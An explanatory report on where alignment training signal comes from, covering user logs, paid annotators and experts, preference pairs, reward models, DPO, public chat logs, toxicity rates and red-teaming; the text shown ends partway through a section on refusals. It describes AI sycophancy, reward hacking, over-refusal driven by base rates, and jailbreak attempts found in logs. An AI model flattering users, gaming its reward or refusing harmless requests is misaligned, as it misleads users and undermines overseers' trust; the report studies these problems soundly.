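# Real user conversations and paid annotation as sources of training signal for aligned AI

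## What are the three sources, and how does a human judgement train a model?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of writing to predict the next word of a text. This training alone is not enough to make a model an assistant. When someone asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers therefore train the model further on evidence of what people want from it.

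An alignment signal is any human-derived information that developers use in training to move a model towards the behaviour they intend. Three groups supply it. Users produce it while pursuing their own purposes, and the record of their conversations is called a user log. Paid annotators write prompts, write answers or judge answers under written instructions; those who aren't required to have specialist knowledge are called crowdworkers. Domain experts, such as doctors or counsellors, judge answers in the field they trained in, usually also for pay. AI models now supply some of the judgements too. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on the subject, that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown, though professional workforces still generate data for the most popular ones.

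### One request, three judges

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend and asks an assistant whether to apologise. The assistant offers two answers. In one, it tells the user that their anger makes sense and that the friend let them down. In the other, it is just as kind but asks how the friend saw the quarrel. Which answer is better?

The person who asked will often prefer the first answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran an experiment close to this case, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to affirm the user's actions or to avoid affirming them. Such affirmation is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People who got the affirming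 version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The study measured intentions after a single chat, so it doesn't show whether people later did less to repair the relationship.

A crowdworker judges the same exchange using a rubric and has no stake in the quarrel. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered as a friend, as a therapist, and with no assigned role. As a friend, it agreed more with the poster's account of events, which the researchers call endorsement. As a therapist, it offered more alternative readings. Then 94 crowdworkers judged a sample of the answers against a list of nine behaviours. They rated the two roles about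 equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. By majority vote, they identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

That figure is based on only 30 instances and takes the two trained raters' shared verdict as the truth. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. The crowdworkers agreed with one another far less than the trained raters did, so clinical training seems to help people recognise this behaviour, though it is still hard to recognise.

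Professional training does not always change how people rate an answer. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists both therapists' and chatbots' answers to real questions from a counselling website. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. The researchers asked only the therapists whether each answer was acceptable from a professional perspective. Counsellors may have little chance to use their expertise if they fill in the same form as everyone else, with items like "Overall, I like this answer".

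The three judges in the quarrel example answer different questions, and none of them has heard the friend's side. The user knows the history from one side and reports whether the answer helped. The crowdworker reports whether the text fits written criteria. The counsellor can report whether the answer would be sound to say to a client.

### From a judgement to a changed model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use annotators. They write good replies to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them, much as it earlier trained on ordinary text. A counsellor, for example, could write a good reply about the quarrel. But Lambert points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

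Most of the human signal after that first stage therefore consists of preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking which is better. The label is relative, so both answers may be poor or both excellent.

Developers cannot put a person beside the model for every answer it tries out in training, so they build a substitute. A reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single number in place of a next word. It takes in a prompt and an answer, and the number is the answer's score. To get from pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the popular choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in this form, where r is the score:

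P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the flattering answer, A, a score of 1.2 and the probing answer, B, a score of 0.4. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) is about 1.49, the formula predicts that a judge picks A with probability 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 69%. The prediction depends only on the gap of 0.8 between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, so a reward has no meaning as an absolute grade.

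For each pair, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the judge picked A and 1.17 if the judge picked B. Training makes small adjustments to the model that reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs, so its scores agree more closely with the judges' choices.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 users pick the flattering answer but only 30 of 100 counsellors do. The gap that best fits the users' labels is log(80/20), about +1.4, while the gap that best fits the counsellors' is log(30/70), about −0.8. If the labels are mixed equally, the best gap is about +0.2, which fits neither group and still favours the flattering answer. The standard formula doesn't account for who made each judgement. It treats every judgement as a noisy reading of one underlying scale of quality.

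The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly one by the name of PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise has two parts:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. If the assistant moves far from its starting point, it may produce text that scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

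This stage can also turn a modest majority preference among judges into something the assistant does almost every time. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the formula's exact optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the quarrel example, the reward gap is 0.8. Suppose for simplicity that A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives the flattering answer 69% of the time, exactly as often as judges choose it, and with β at 0.2 it does so 98% of the time. A real training run may not reach the optimum, but it pushes the assistant in the same direction, which makes the choice of judges more important.

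Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal with fewer parts. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the formula for the optimum can be inverted to calculate, from the assistant's probabilities, the reward that would have produced them. That implied reward is β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that cancels because it is the same for both answers in a pair. Substituting this reward into Bradley–Terry lets the assistant train directly on the preference pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, with the largest corrections where the assistant currently has the order wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO uses the same labels, so an 80–20 preference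 for flattery influences the model as it would through a reward model.

### Prompts, answers and labels

A preference dataset holds more than labels, and this matters for any comparison of sources. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the process that generates such a dataset as a product of three factors:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answer A, answer B | prompt) × Pr(label | answer A, answer B, prompt)

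The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the prompt distribution, which is how often each kind of request occurs, such as questions about quarrels or spreadsheets. The second describes where the competing answers come from, which is nearly always one or more models. The third describes how those answers are judged.

Each factor limits the next. If no prompt in the data concerns a quarrel, the data won't include the judges' views on quarrels. If both answers to a prompt about a quarrel take the user's side, even a wise judge can't choose one that doesn't. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur between paired answers a dataset's measurable preferences, and the differences that predict the labels its expressed preferences. They found that both varied widely across seven datasets.

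A source can supply one factor while the others come from elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to train InstructGPT, a model family that was a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. The contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and ranked four to nine of the models' answers at a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt.

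The prompts came mostly from elsewhere. Customers of OpenAI's programming interface had typed them into a test page, the Playground, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. The team capped the number of prompts from any one customer at 200 and filtered personal details out of the training set. The mix differed a good deal by stage:

| Training stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers |
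|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors account for most of the first row because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions, which the model handled badly, so contractors had to write the first batch. The count slightly overstates their work, because the team built several training examples from some single instructions. Once an instruction-following model existed, customers began sending it real requests, and they supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of them for reinforcement learning.

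So the two sources were mixed from the start, with customers deciding what the model practised on and contractors deciding what counted as a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor with only the prompt to go on may misjudge what its writer wanted, and could not see where the answer would be used. The researchers also influenced the contractors' judgements by writing their instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. Those instructions ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but below them in the final evaluation.

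To check whether the result merely fit the taste of 40 people, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. Reward models also predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors they had not seen 69.6% of the time. These results are decent evidence of generalisation from one contractor to another, but much weaker evidence about customers, who took no part in the main evaluation. The customers were also an odd sample, drawn for most of the project from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Domain experts had no separate role. The general instruction to contractors was to skip any item that called for expertise they lacked, so the questions where expertise matters most were the most likely to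 go unlabelled.

The split can also occur within user data. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a model at Meta on WildChat, a public set of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They kept the users' messages and had a Llama model write new replies for the assistant. In one of their two methods, the model used the user's next message to rewrite an answer, and the rewrite was treated as the better of the pair. In the other, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model picked the best and the worst using a summary of that user's past conversations. No user judged either of those two answers. In the rewriting method, the user had complained about an answer by ChatGPT that is no longer in the data. Both methods can accurately be described as "trained on real user conversations", but that description doesn't specify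 the second and third factors.

The same three factors help in interpreting experiments. Chi and colleagues gave crowdworkers and clinically trained raters the same answers to the same posts, so a gap between the groups' ratings must come from the judging or from the crowdworkers' slightly different rubric. Training one model on a user log and another on a contractor dataset changes the prompts, the answers and the judges at once. If the second model turns out safer, the difference may come entirely from the prompts or the answers.

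The table shows the typical arrangement for each source. It lists crowdworkers and domain experts separately, although hired experts are also paid annotators.

| | Users | Crowdworkers | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompt | The user, for a real purpose | The crowdworker, on request, or a user | The expert, or a user |
| Who judges | The same user, if anyone | A crowdworker, usually a stranger to the prompt's writer | An expert, usually a stranger to the prompt's writer |
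| What they are told | Next to nothing: a thumbs-up button, or "which do you prefer?" | Written instructions, often long, with rules for trade-offs | Written instructions, on top of the norms of a profession |
| What they gain | The answer itself | Pay | Pay, and sometimes very little of it |
| What they can check | Whether the answer served their purpose | Whether the text fits the instructions, and simple facts | Whether the content is sound by the standards of the field |

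Research studies don't always pay experts more than lay people. Wang and colleagues paid each lay participant $10 for about 15 minutes, but entered the therapists in a draw for one $100 gift card.

The first two rows of the table differ on a question that Lambert reports is still open, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, who also worked on InstructGPT. The question is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, since the person who asked may prefer an answer that flatters them. A separate judge is harder to flatter, but long conversations then become impractical to collect, because someone has to choose each answer before the next message can be written. In the case of the quarrel, using a separate judge also removes the only person in the process who was there.

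## How do real users' requests differ from those written for annotation?

A model gets practice only on the requests in its training data, so the distribution of prompts is a natural place to start comparing the two sources. Companies that run assistants keep most user logs private, but two large collections are public, and outside researchers rely on them heavily.

### Two public logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, if they agreed to the collection and release of their conversations. The chatbots were on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts demonstrations of AI models, and required no account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. An IP address identifies a network connection, and is used here as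 a proxy for a person because nobody logged in. The average conversation has 2.5 turns, each consisting of a message and its reply, and 41% have more than one turn. English accounts for 53% of the turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. An automatic classifier put 62% of a sample of English conversations under creative writing or help with writing, 14% under analysis and explanation, and only 7% under coding.

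The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), came from a free website that offered 25 models from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two they chose side by side, or use Chatbot Arena, which paired two anonymous models at random. The team published leaderboards to keep people coming back. The release holds one million conversations, with 2.0 turns on average, from 210,479 IP addresses. Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages, while Zhao and colleagues counted 65 in the same data with a different detector, so the share of English, 78% of turns, is a safer basis for comparing the collections. Zheng and colleagues also sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topic clusters, and most of the questions concerned coding and software.

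*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes LMSYS users as coming to evaluate models and WildChat users as coming with everyday tasks, and finds more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in the LMSYS conversations. For example, someone testing a model might type a riddle they already know the answer to, while someone with a task to finish might paste in a letter they have to send. *WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that maps both collections, and likewise reports more creative writing in WildChat and unusual clusters of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

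The contrast is less clear than this suggests. The description of people as evaluators fits Chatbot Arena best, but nearly half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, and Vicuna was the site's default model. Many of those visitors may have just opened the page and started typing. Following individuals over time would help to settle this, but *RAW* (2026), a study of how deployed models refuse requests, notes that the release has no timestamps or user identifiers.

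### Prompts written on request

Both teams compared their logs with older collections of prompts written on request. The table combines the two teams' counts. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of crowdworker judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Conversations | People or addresses | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user message | Languages |
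|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | 2.5 | 296 | 53% English |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 2.0 | 70 | 78% English |
| Open Assistant | 46,283 | 13,500 | 2.3 | 33 | 56% English |
| HH-RLHF | 338,704 | 143 | 2.3 | 19 | One language |
| Dolly | 15,011 | Not given | 1.0 | 110 | One language |

Length is the most visible difference. The average WildChat message is about 15 times as long as the average HH-RLHF message, probably because a crowdworker inventing a request has no contract or half-finished essay to paste in. WildChat messages also vary widely in length (a standard deviation of 1,609 tokens), so a minority of very long ones pulls up the average. The instructions given to annotators also affect length, since Dolly's writers produced longer prompts than visitors to the LMSYS site did.

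The number of contributors may matter more than length. By Zheng and colleagues' count, HH-RLHF's 143 contributors each took part in more than 2,000 conversations on average, so the range of requests depends on what those 143 people could think of under one set of instructions. A project can, however, recruit speakers of many languages, and Open Assistant is nearly as multilingual as WildChat.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that users' requests largely cover what annotators write. They trained a copy of the same small model on the opening prompts of each collection, then measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat's user prompts predicted Open Assistant better than any copy except the one trained on Open Assistant itself, and it came close to the best scores on Dolly. But each copy trained on 70% of its own collection, and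 the collections differ greatly in size, so the amount of training data may explain part of the WildChat copy's advantage.

Jin and colleagues measured variety more directly. They took 500 examples each from HH-RLHF, from HelpSteer2 (an Nvidia dataset in which annotators rated the answers) and from the preference data they had built out of WildChat. An embedding model turned the context of each example into a long list of numbers, which works as a direction in space. Texts about similar things point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaged over pairs, the distances were:

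- WildChat: 0.865
- HelpSteer2: 0.848
- HH-RLHF: 0.751

Two randomly chosen WildChat contexts are less alike than two from either annotated set, HelpSteer2 or HH-RLHF. The gap with HelpSteer2 is tiny because most of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their own ChatGPT conversations. HH-RLHF is the better comparison between users and annotators because crowdworkers wrote its prompts, and there the gap is large.

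How much broader is WildChat, then? The score can't say. Suppose a dataset has N equally common topics, requests on the same topic are identical, and requests on different topics are always a distance d apart. Two random requests share a topic with probability 1/N, so the average distance is

d × (1 − 1/N)

With d at 0.9, the three scores correspond to about 26 topics for WildChat, 17 for HelpSteer2 and 6 for HH-RLHF. With d at 0.87, they correspond to about 174, 40 and 7. The order stays the same, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the value assumed for d. The estimates are even less reliable because prompts within a real topic vary and some topics are more common than others.

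Deng and colleagues used the same embedding model for their maps and found that some clusters formed around languages rather than subjects, so requests for the same cover letter in Russian and English may count as diverse. Jin and colleagues had also already removed a large block of repetitive prompts from the WildChat sample.

A sample of 500 is also too small to reliably capture rare requests, some of which matter a great deal for safety. If one request in a thousand is of a given kind, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. In *Who's in Charge?*, for example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found serious potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Such problems were concentrated in subjects like relationships and health.

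### Why the mix matters

Average distance doesn't measure how often each kind of request occurs, and that frequency can determine whether a new model is an improvement. Suppose a developer trains a model on annotators' prompts, which are mostly short factual questions, and the model learns to give brisk, tidy answers. Its answers to factual questions improve, but its answers to other kinds of requests get somewhat worse.

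| Kind of request | Share of annotators' prompts | Share of users' prompts | Good answers before | Good answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | 60% | 20% | 72% | 82% |
| Rewriting a long pasted text | 20% | 50% | 65% | 59% |
| Personal advice | 20% | 30% | 60% | 58% |

The overall score is the average of the success rates, weighted by share of requests. It rises from 68.2% to 72.6% on the annotators' mix but falls from 64.9% to 63.3% on the users' mix. The developer therefore sees a gain of 4.4 points in testing, even though the model has become 1.6 points worse for users.

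The result in this example would be the same even if the annotators judged every answer accurately. If the ratio of rewriting to advice requests among users stays at five to three, the new model is better for them only when factual questions make up more than about 31% of their requests. A developer who doesn't know the real share can't tell whether the new model is better for users.

Likewise, tuning a model to the mix of requests in WildChat, a public log, helps ordinary users only to the extent that those requests resemble their own.

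### Do the public logs look like ordinary use?

The developers' own studies are the obvious yardstick. OpenAI's best-known study drew on samples of 1.5 million queries and found that non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use, ITPro reported. OpenAI now updates its figures regularly, and the latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI notes that the figures probably understate business and technical use because they leave out companies' accounts and Codex, its coding agent.

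Anthropic's users have a different profile. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The mix also changes over time. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between two samples, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The two companies categorize requests differently, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable, but clearly no single mix of requests represents what users want.

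WildChat's mix of requests differs widely from ChatGPT's. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) labelled 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia using OpenAI's categories. They classed 61% as work-related, compared with 37% in OpenAI's global data. Users wanted the model to produce something in 75% of the conversations (40% in OpenAI's data) and asked for information or advice in 14% (42% in OpenAI's data).

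Ma and colleagues read this mainly as a sign that Australians use ChatGPT in their own way, but given their other results, WildChat itself may explain it at least as well. They also labelled 8,000 conversations from each of four other countries, and the work share was above OpenAI's global figure in every one, ranging from 41% in the United Kingdom to 84% in China. Persian is the second most common language in the Australian sample, at 11%, which seems too high for Australia's population. Ma and colleagues warn, though, that the samples were not designed for comparison.

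*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with random samples of Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations from 2024, labelling both with the same classifier. WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's heaviest users. Over the period studied, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. Copilot sits beside a search engine, which presumably raises its share of lookups and explains some of the gap between the two datasets. Even so, Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents practised "power" users and contains a lot of traffic that isn't conversation.

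Some of that traffic comes in clusters of related requests. Deng and colleagues found a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which Jin and colleagues removed before training. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports more than 200,000 transcripts connected with the game Blockman Go in WildChat-4.8M, an extended release that runs to mid-2025. The study tentatively attributes them to someone using the free service to run an online agent. They make up over 6% of the roughly 3.2 million conversations the study used from the release. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in batches.

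Repeat use is just as uneven. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded addresses that appeared under more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed fewer than 0.2% of addresses (3,099) but about a fifth of the conversations (677,000). Many of these addresses were probably shared networks, such as a university's, rather than individuals. Either way, a developer who samples conversations at random from the raw log will draw about a fifth of them from these few addresses.

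The way WildChat recruited people explains some of this. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that a free service with no login might draw people on lower incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who want to push the model into prohibited content. The second guess fits the users' locations, since about 30% of them, by IP address, are in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. It also fits their languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. In WildChat, the leading non-English languages are Chinese and Russian, and Spanish makes up under 3% of turns.

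Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as tilted towards casual use, which seems to contradict Hicke and Tomlinson's finding. Both may be right, because the skew depends on the comparison. WildChat's stories and image prompts look casual compared with Claude use, roughly 30% of which is computer and mathematical work, but WildChat looks more work-oriented when compared with people looking things up on Bing.

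Companies' usage data need checking, because the companies choose what to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the researcher Anka Reuel told Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) now offers a partial check. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Personal use came to between 55% and 64% in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. These findings are much closer to OpenAI's than to WildChat's. The participants were not a representative sample either, since the researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. They are crowdworkers who also use ChatGPT, which suggests that the gap between users' prompts and annotators' prompts depends a lot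 on the situation people write in, and not only on who they are.

An unrepresentative log can still be useful. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. These forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the team used WildChat conversations instead, the forecasts were weaker but still informative, which is a decent result for researchers without access to a company's logs.

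### Requests that never reach a log

Even a perfectly representative log would record only what people asked of one product at one time, and most obviously it would leave out everyone who doesn't use that product. Anthropic's June report finds that transport, food preparation and construction workers are under-represented in Claude sessions relative to their share of American employment. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors don't include people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine. More data from current users wouldn't show whether these people would ask for different things.

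Logs also contain few tasks that a model can't yet do, because people rarely ask for them. The share of ChatGPT messages that involve images and other media rose to 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), though people presumably wanted pictures before then. WildChat's extended release stops in July 2025, and its newest model is GPT-4.1-mini, so it contains few of the long tasks that people now give to AI agents.

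Logs of real conversations also leave out people who choose not to share theirs. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and anything with a file attached. People are probably quickest to opt out when the matter is private or commercially sensitive. If so, the logs have the least data where a mistake would harm the user most. The size of this effect is hard to measure because the missing conversations can't be studied.

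The missing requests that are hardest to detect are those that people have learned not to make. The closest evidence comes from *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), which followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 sessions. Path dependence means that early, partly accidental choices shape what comes later. The researchers separated what each opening message asked for from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you", and counted a new type whenever a message differed enough from all of that user's earlier ones.

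Users settled quickly into habits of wording. From curves fitted for their long-term users, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the average person had tried about two types of wording after five sessions and three or four after twenty. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Much of that difference is surely personality, but early use was still strongly linked to later use in a statistical model that allowed for differences between users. The researchers say their data can't establish cause.

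The number of task types, by contrast, kept growing in a nearly straight line, by roughly two every three sessions, to about 14 after twenty. OpenAI's June figures show similar growth, with users having tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up. So the study shows people giving up on ways of asking rather than on whole areas of use, which can matter just as much if the model would have done the job with different wording.

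People may adjust their requests to what they think a model can handle. One hint is that WildChat users' wording became more varied again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Similarly, someone who asked GPT-3.5 to check a sum in 2023 and got nonsense may never have asked again. The log would then contain one failed attempt and no later ones, just as it would if the person had lost interest. A developer who trains on the log would get almost no signal about sums from that person, even if the model has since improved, but could still pay an annotator to write the question.

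## Where does adversarial content come from, and what can it teach?

Some of the requests a model most needs to handle well ask for something harmful. Logs contain such requests both from people who want the harmful help and from people who are testing the model, and the two groups may send exactly the same words. Developers also pay red-teamers to provoke harmful or faulty output so that they can study and fix it. Dishonest feedback is a separate problem, in which someone rates answers falsely to distort what a model learns. The conversation itself may look harmless even though its rating is false.

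### How much of the logs do detectors flag?

Published rates come from automatic detectors, which score the text of a message but not the sender's purpose. Zhao and colleagues ran two of them on WildChat. Detoxify, a freely available classifier that they set to a low threshold, flagged 8.12% of user turns, and OpenAI's Moderation service flagged 6.05%. At least one flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read some of the messages that only one detector had flagged and found most of them toxic, so each detector misses a lot of toxic content.

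The table uses only OpenAI Moderation, because a fair comparison between collections requires the same detector. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed the labels on all 1.5 million English user turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *ShareChat* (2025) covers conversations that people chose to make public, which probably lowers its rate of flagged content.

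| Collection | User turns flagged by OpenAI Moderation | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, all English turns | 3.65% | Zeng and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, sample of 1,000 | 3.08% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | *ShareChat* |
| Open Assistant | 0.53% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Dolly | 0.00% | Zhao and colleagues |

The LMSYS rate is higher when measured by conversation. Zheng and colleagues found that 54,427 of the million conversations (5.4%) contained at least one flagged message, from either the user or the model. They expect the true number to be higher, because the detector missed many harmful messages that they found by hand.

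WildChat's rate is about 11 times Open Assistant's, unsurprisingly, since volunteers writing examples for a helpful assistant have little reason to ask for anything toxic. For part of HH-RLHF (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers, so the share of harmful attempts depends on how many such tasks Anthropic commissioned. The same is true of an older safety dataset that *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reused for experiments at Meta. Crowdworkers required to write difficult adversarial messages produced half of its 30,000 messages, and 10% of all the messages are unsafe. Neither dataset can therefore show how often users ask for harmful things.

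The toxicity rates in these logs are a poor measure of how often people want help with violence or crime, because much of the flagged content is sexual. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user turns that Moderation flagged were sexual, and much of that is presumably fiction, given how many people used the service for creative writing. Sexual content also appeared in 62% of the flagged LMSYS conversations.

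Many of the messages are also copies. Zeng and colleagues found that 37% of flagged turns were exact copies of earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues traced many jailbreak attempts to texts circulating online. Even so, WildChat contains a wider range of toxic uses than the older collections they compared it with. The open version of its extended release lacks most of this material because it leaves out flagged conversations.

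Rates also vary by model. Zheng and colleagues found a flagged user message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B and 5% for GPT-4. The model's behaviour probably explains little of this. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of opening messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.2% to 7.0% across models, while the share flagged after a reply ranged only from 0.3% to 2.3%. Users write opening messages before the model has responded, so most of the variation must come from who chose each model, or from which messages they expected it to refuse. Developers therefore can't assume that the rate in a public log applies to their own products.

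The rate also doesn't reveal users' intent. Zeng and colleagues used an AI judge to examine 223 messages that Moderation had flagged for harassment or hate but that their own list of hostile phrases had not. Only 8% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked it to produce something toxic, often in a fill-in-the-blank format, which looks more like testing than a sincere request for toxic content.

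### What red-teamers and logs each supply

Red-teamers can supply many harmful cases quickly. If one request in a thousand is seriously harmful, a developer has to search about a million logged requests to find a thousand examples, while a red team can write them directly. The labels are also reliable, because the person who wrote each case knows what they were trying to get the model to do. Red teams can also write cases for dangers that don't appear in any log yet, such as misuse of an ability the model has only just gained. Purpose-built data can also cover rare harms evenly. The research institute Ai2 describes its WildGuardMix dataset as carefully balanced, with 92,000 labelled examples across 13 categories of risk.

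Red-teamers only pretend to have harmful intent, though, and their contract sets how many attempts they make. Logs contain requests from people who meant what they asked, in roughly the proportions that users sent them. They also contain harmless requests that look harmful. A nurse may ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, and a forum moderator may paste in an abusive post to ask whether it breaks the rules. People paid to provoke harm have no reason to write these requests. Developers can commission them separately, but annotators then have to guess which ones real users send.

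Zeng and colleagues estimated that only about 40% of the matches for their list of hostile phrases were actually hostile. The false alarms included fiction, quoted text, code, and ordinary prompts that demanded a yes-or-no answer.

Logs can also train better detectors. Zheng and colleagues took a thousand flagged LMSYS messages from each of five categories, added a thousand ordinary ones, had GPT-4 explain each label, and trained the small model Vicuna-7B on the result. They tested it on 110 hard messages, chosen mainly because an earlier version of OpenAI Moderation had missed them. Training raised Vicuna-7B's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. The test was small, and the training labels came from software rather than people. For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled a sample of real requests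 by hand, so developers can test detectors against human judgements.

### Teaching a model when to refuse

A model trained on data with a high share of harmful content may refuse too much, and test results can hide this. For example, a filter might catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. The table shows its average results on 10,000 requests as the harmful share changes.

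| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 of 10 | 99.9 of 9,990 | 9% |

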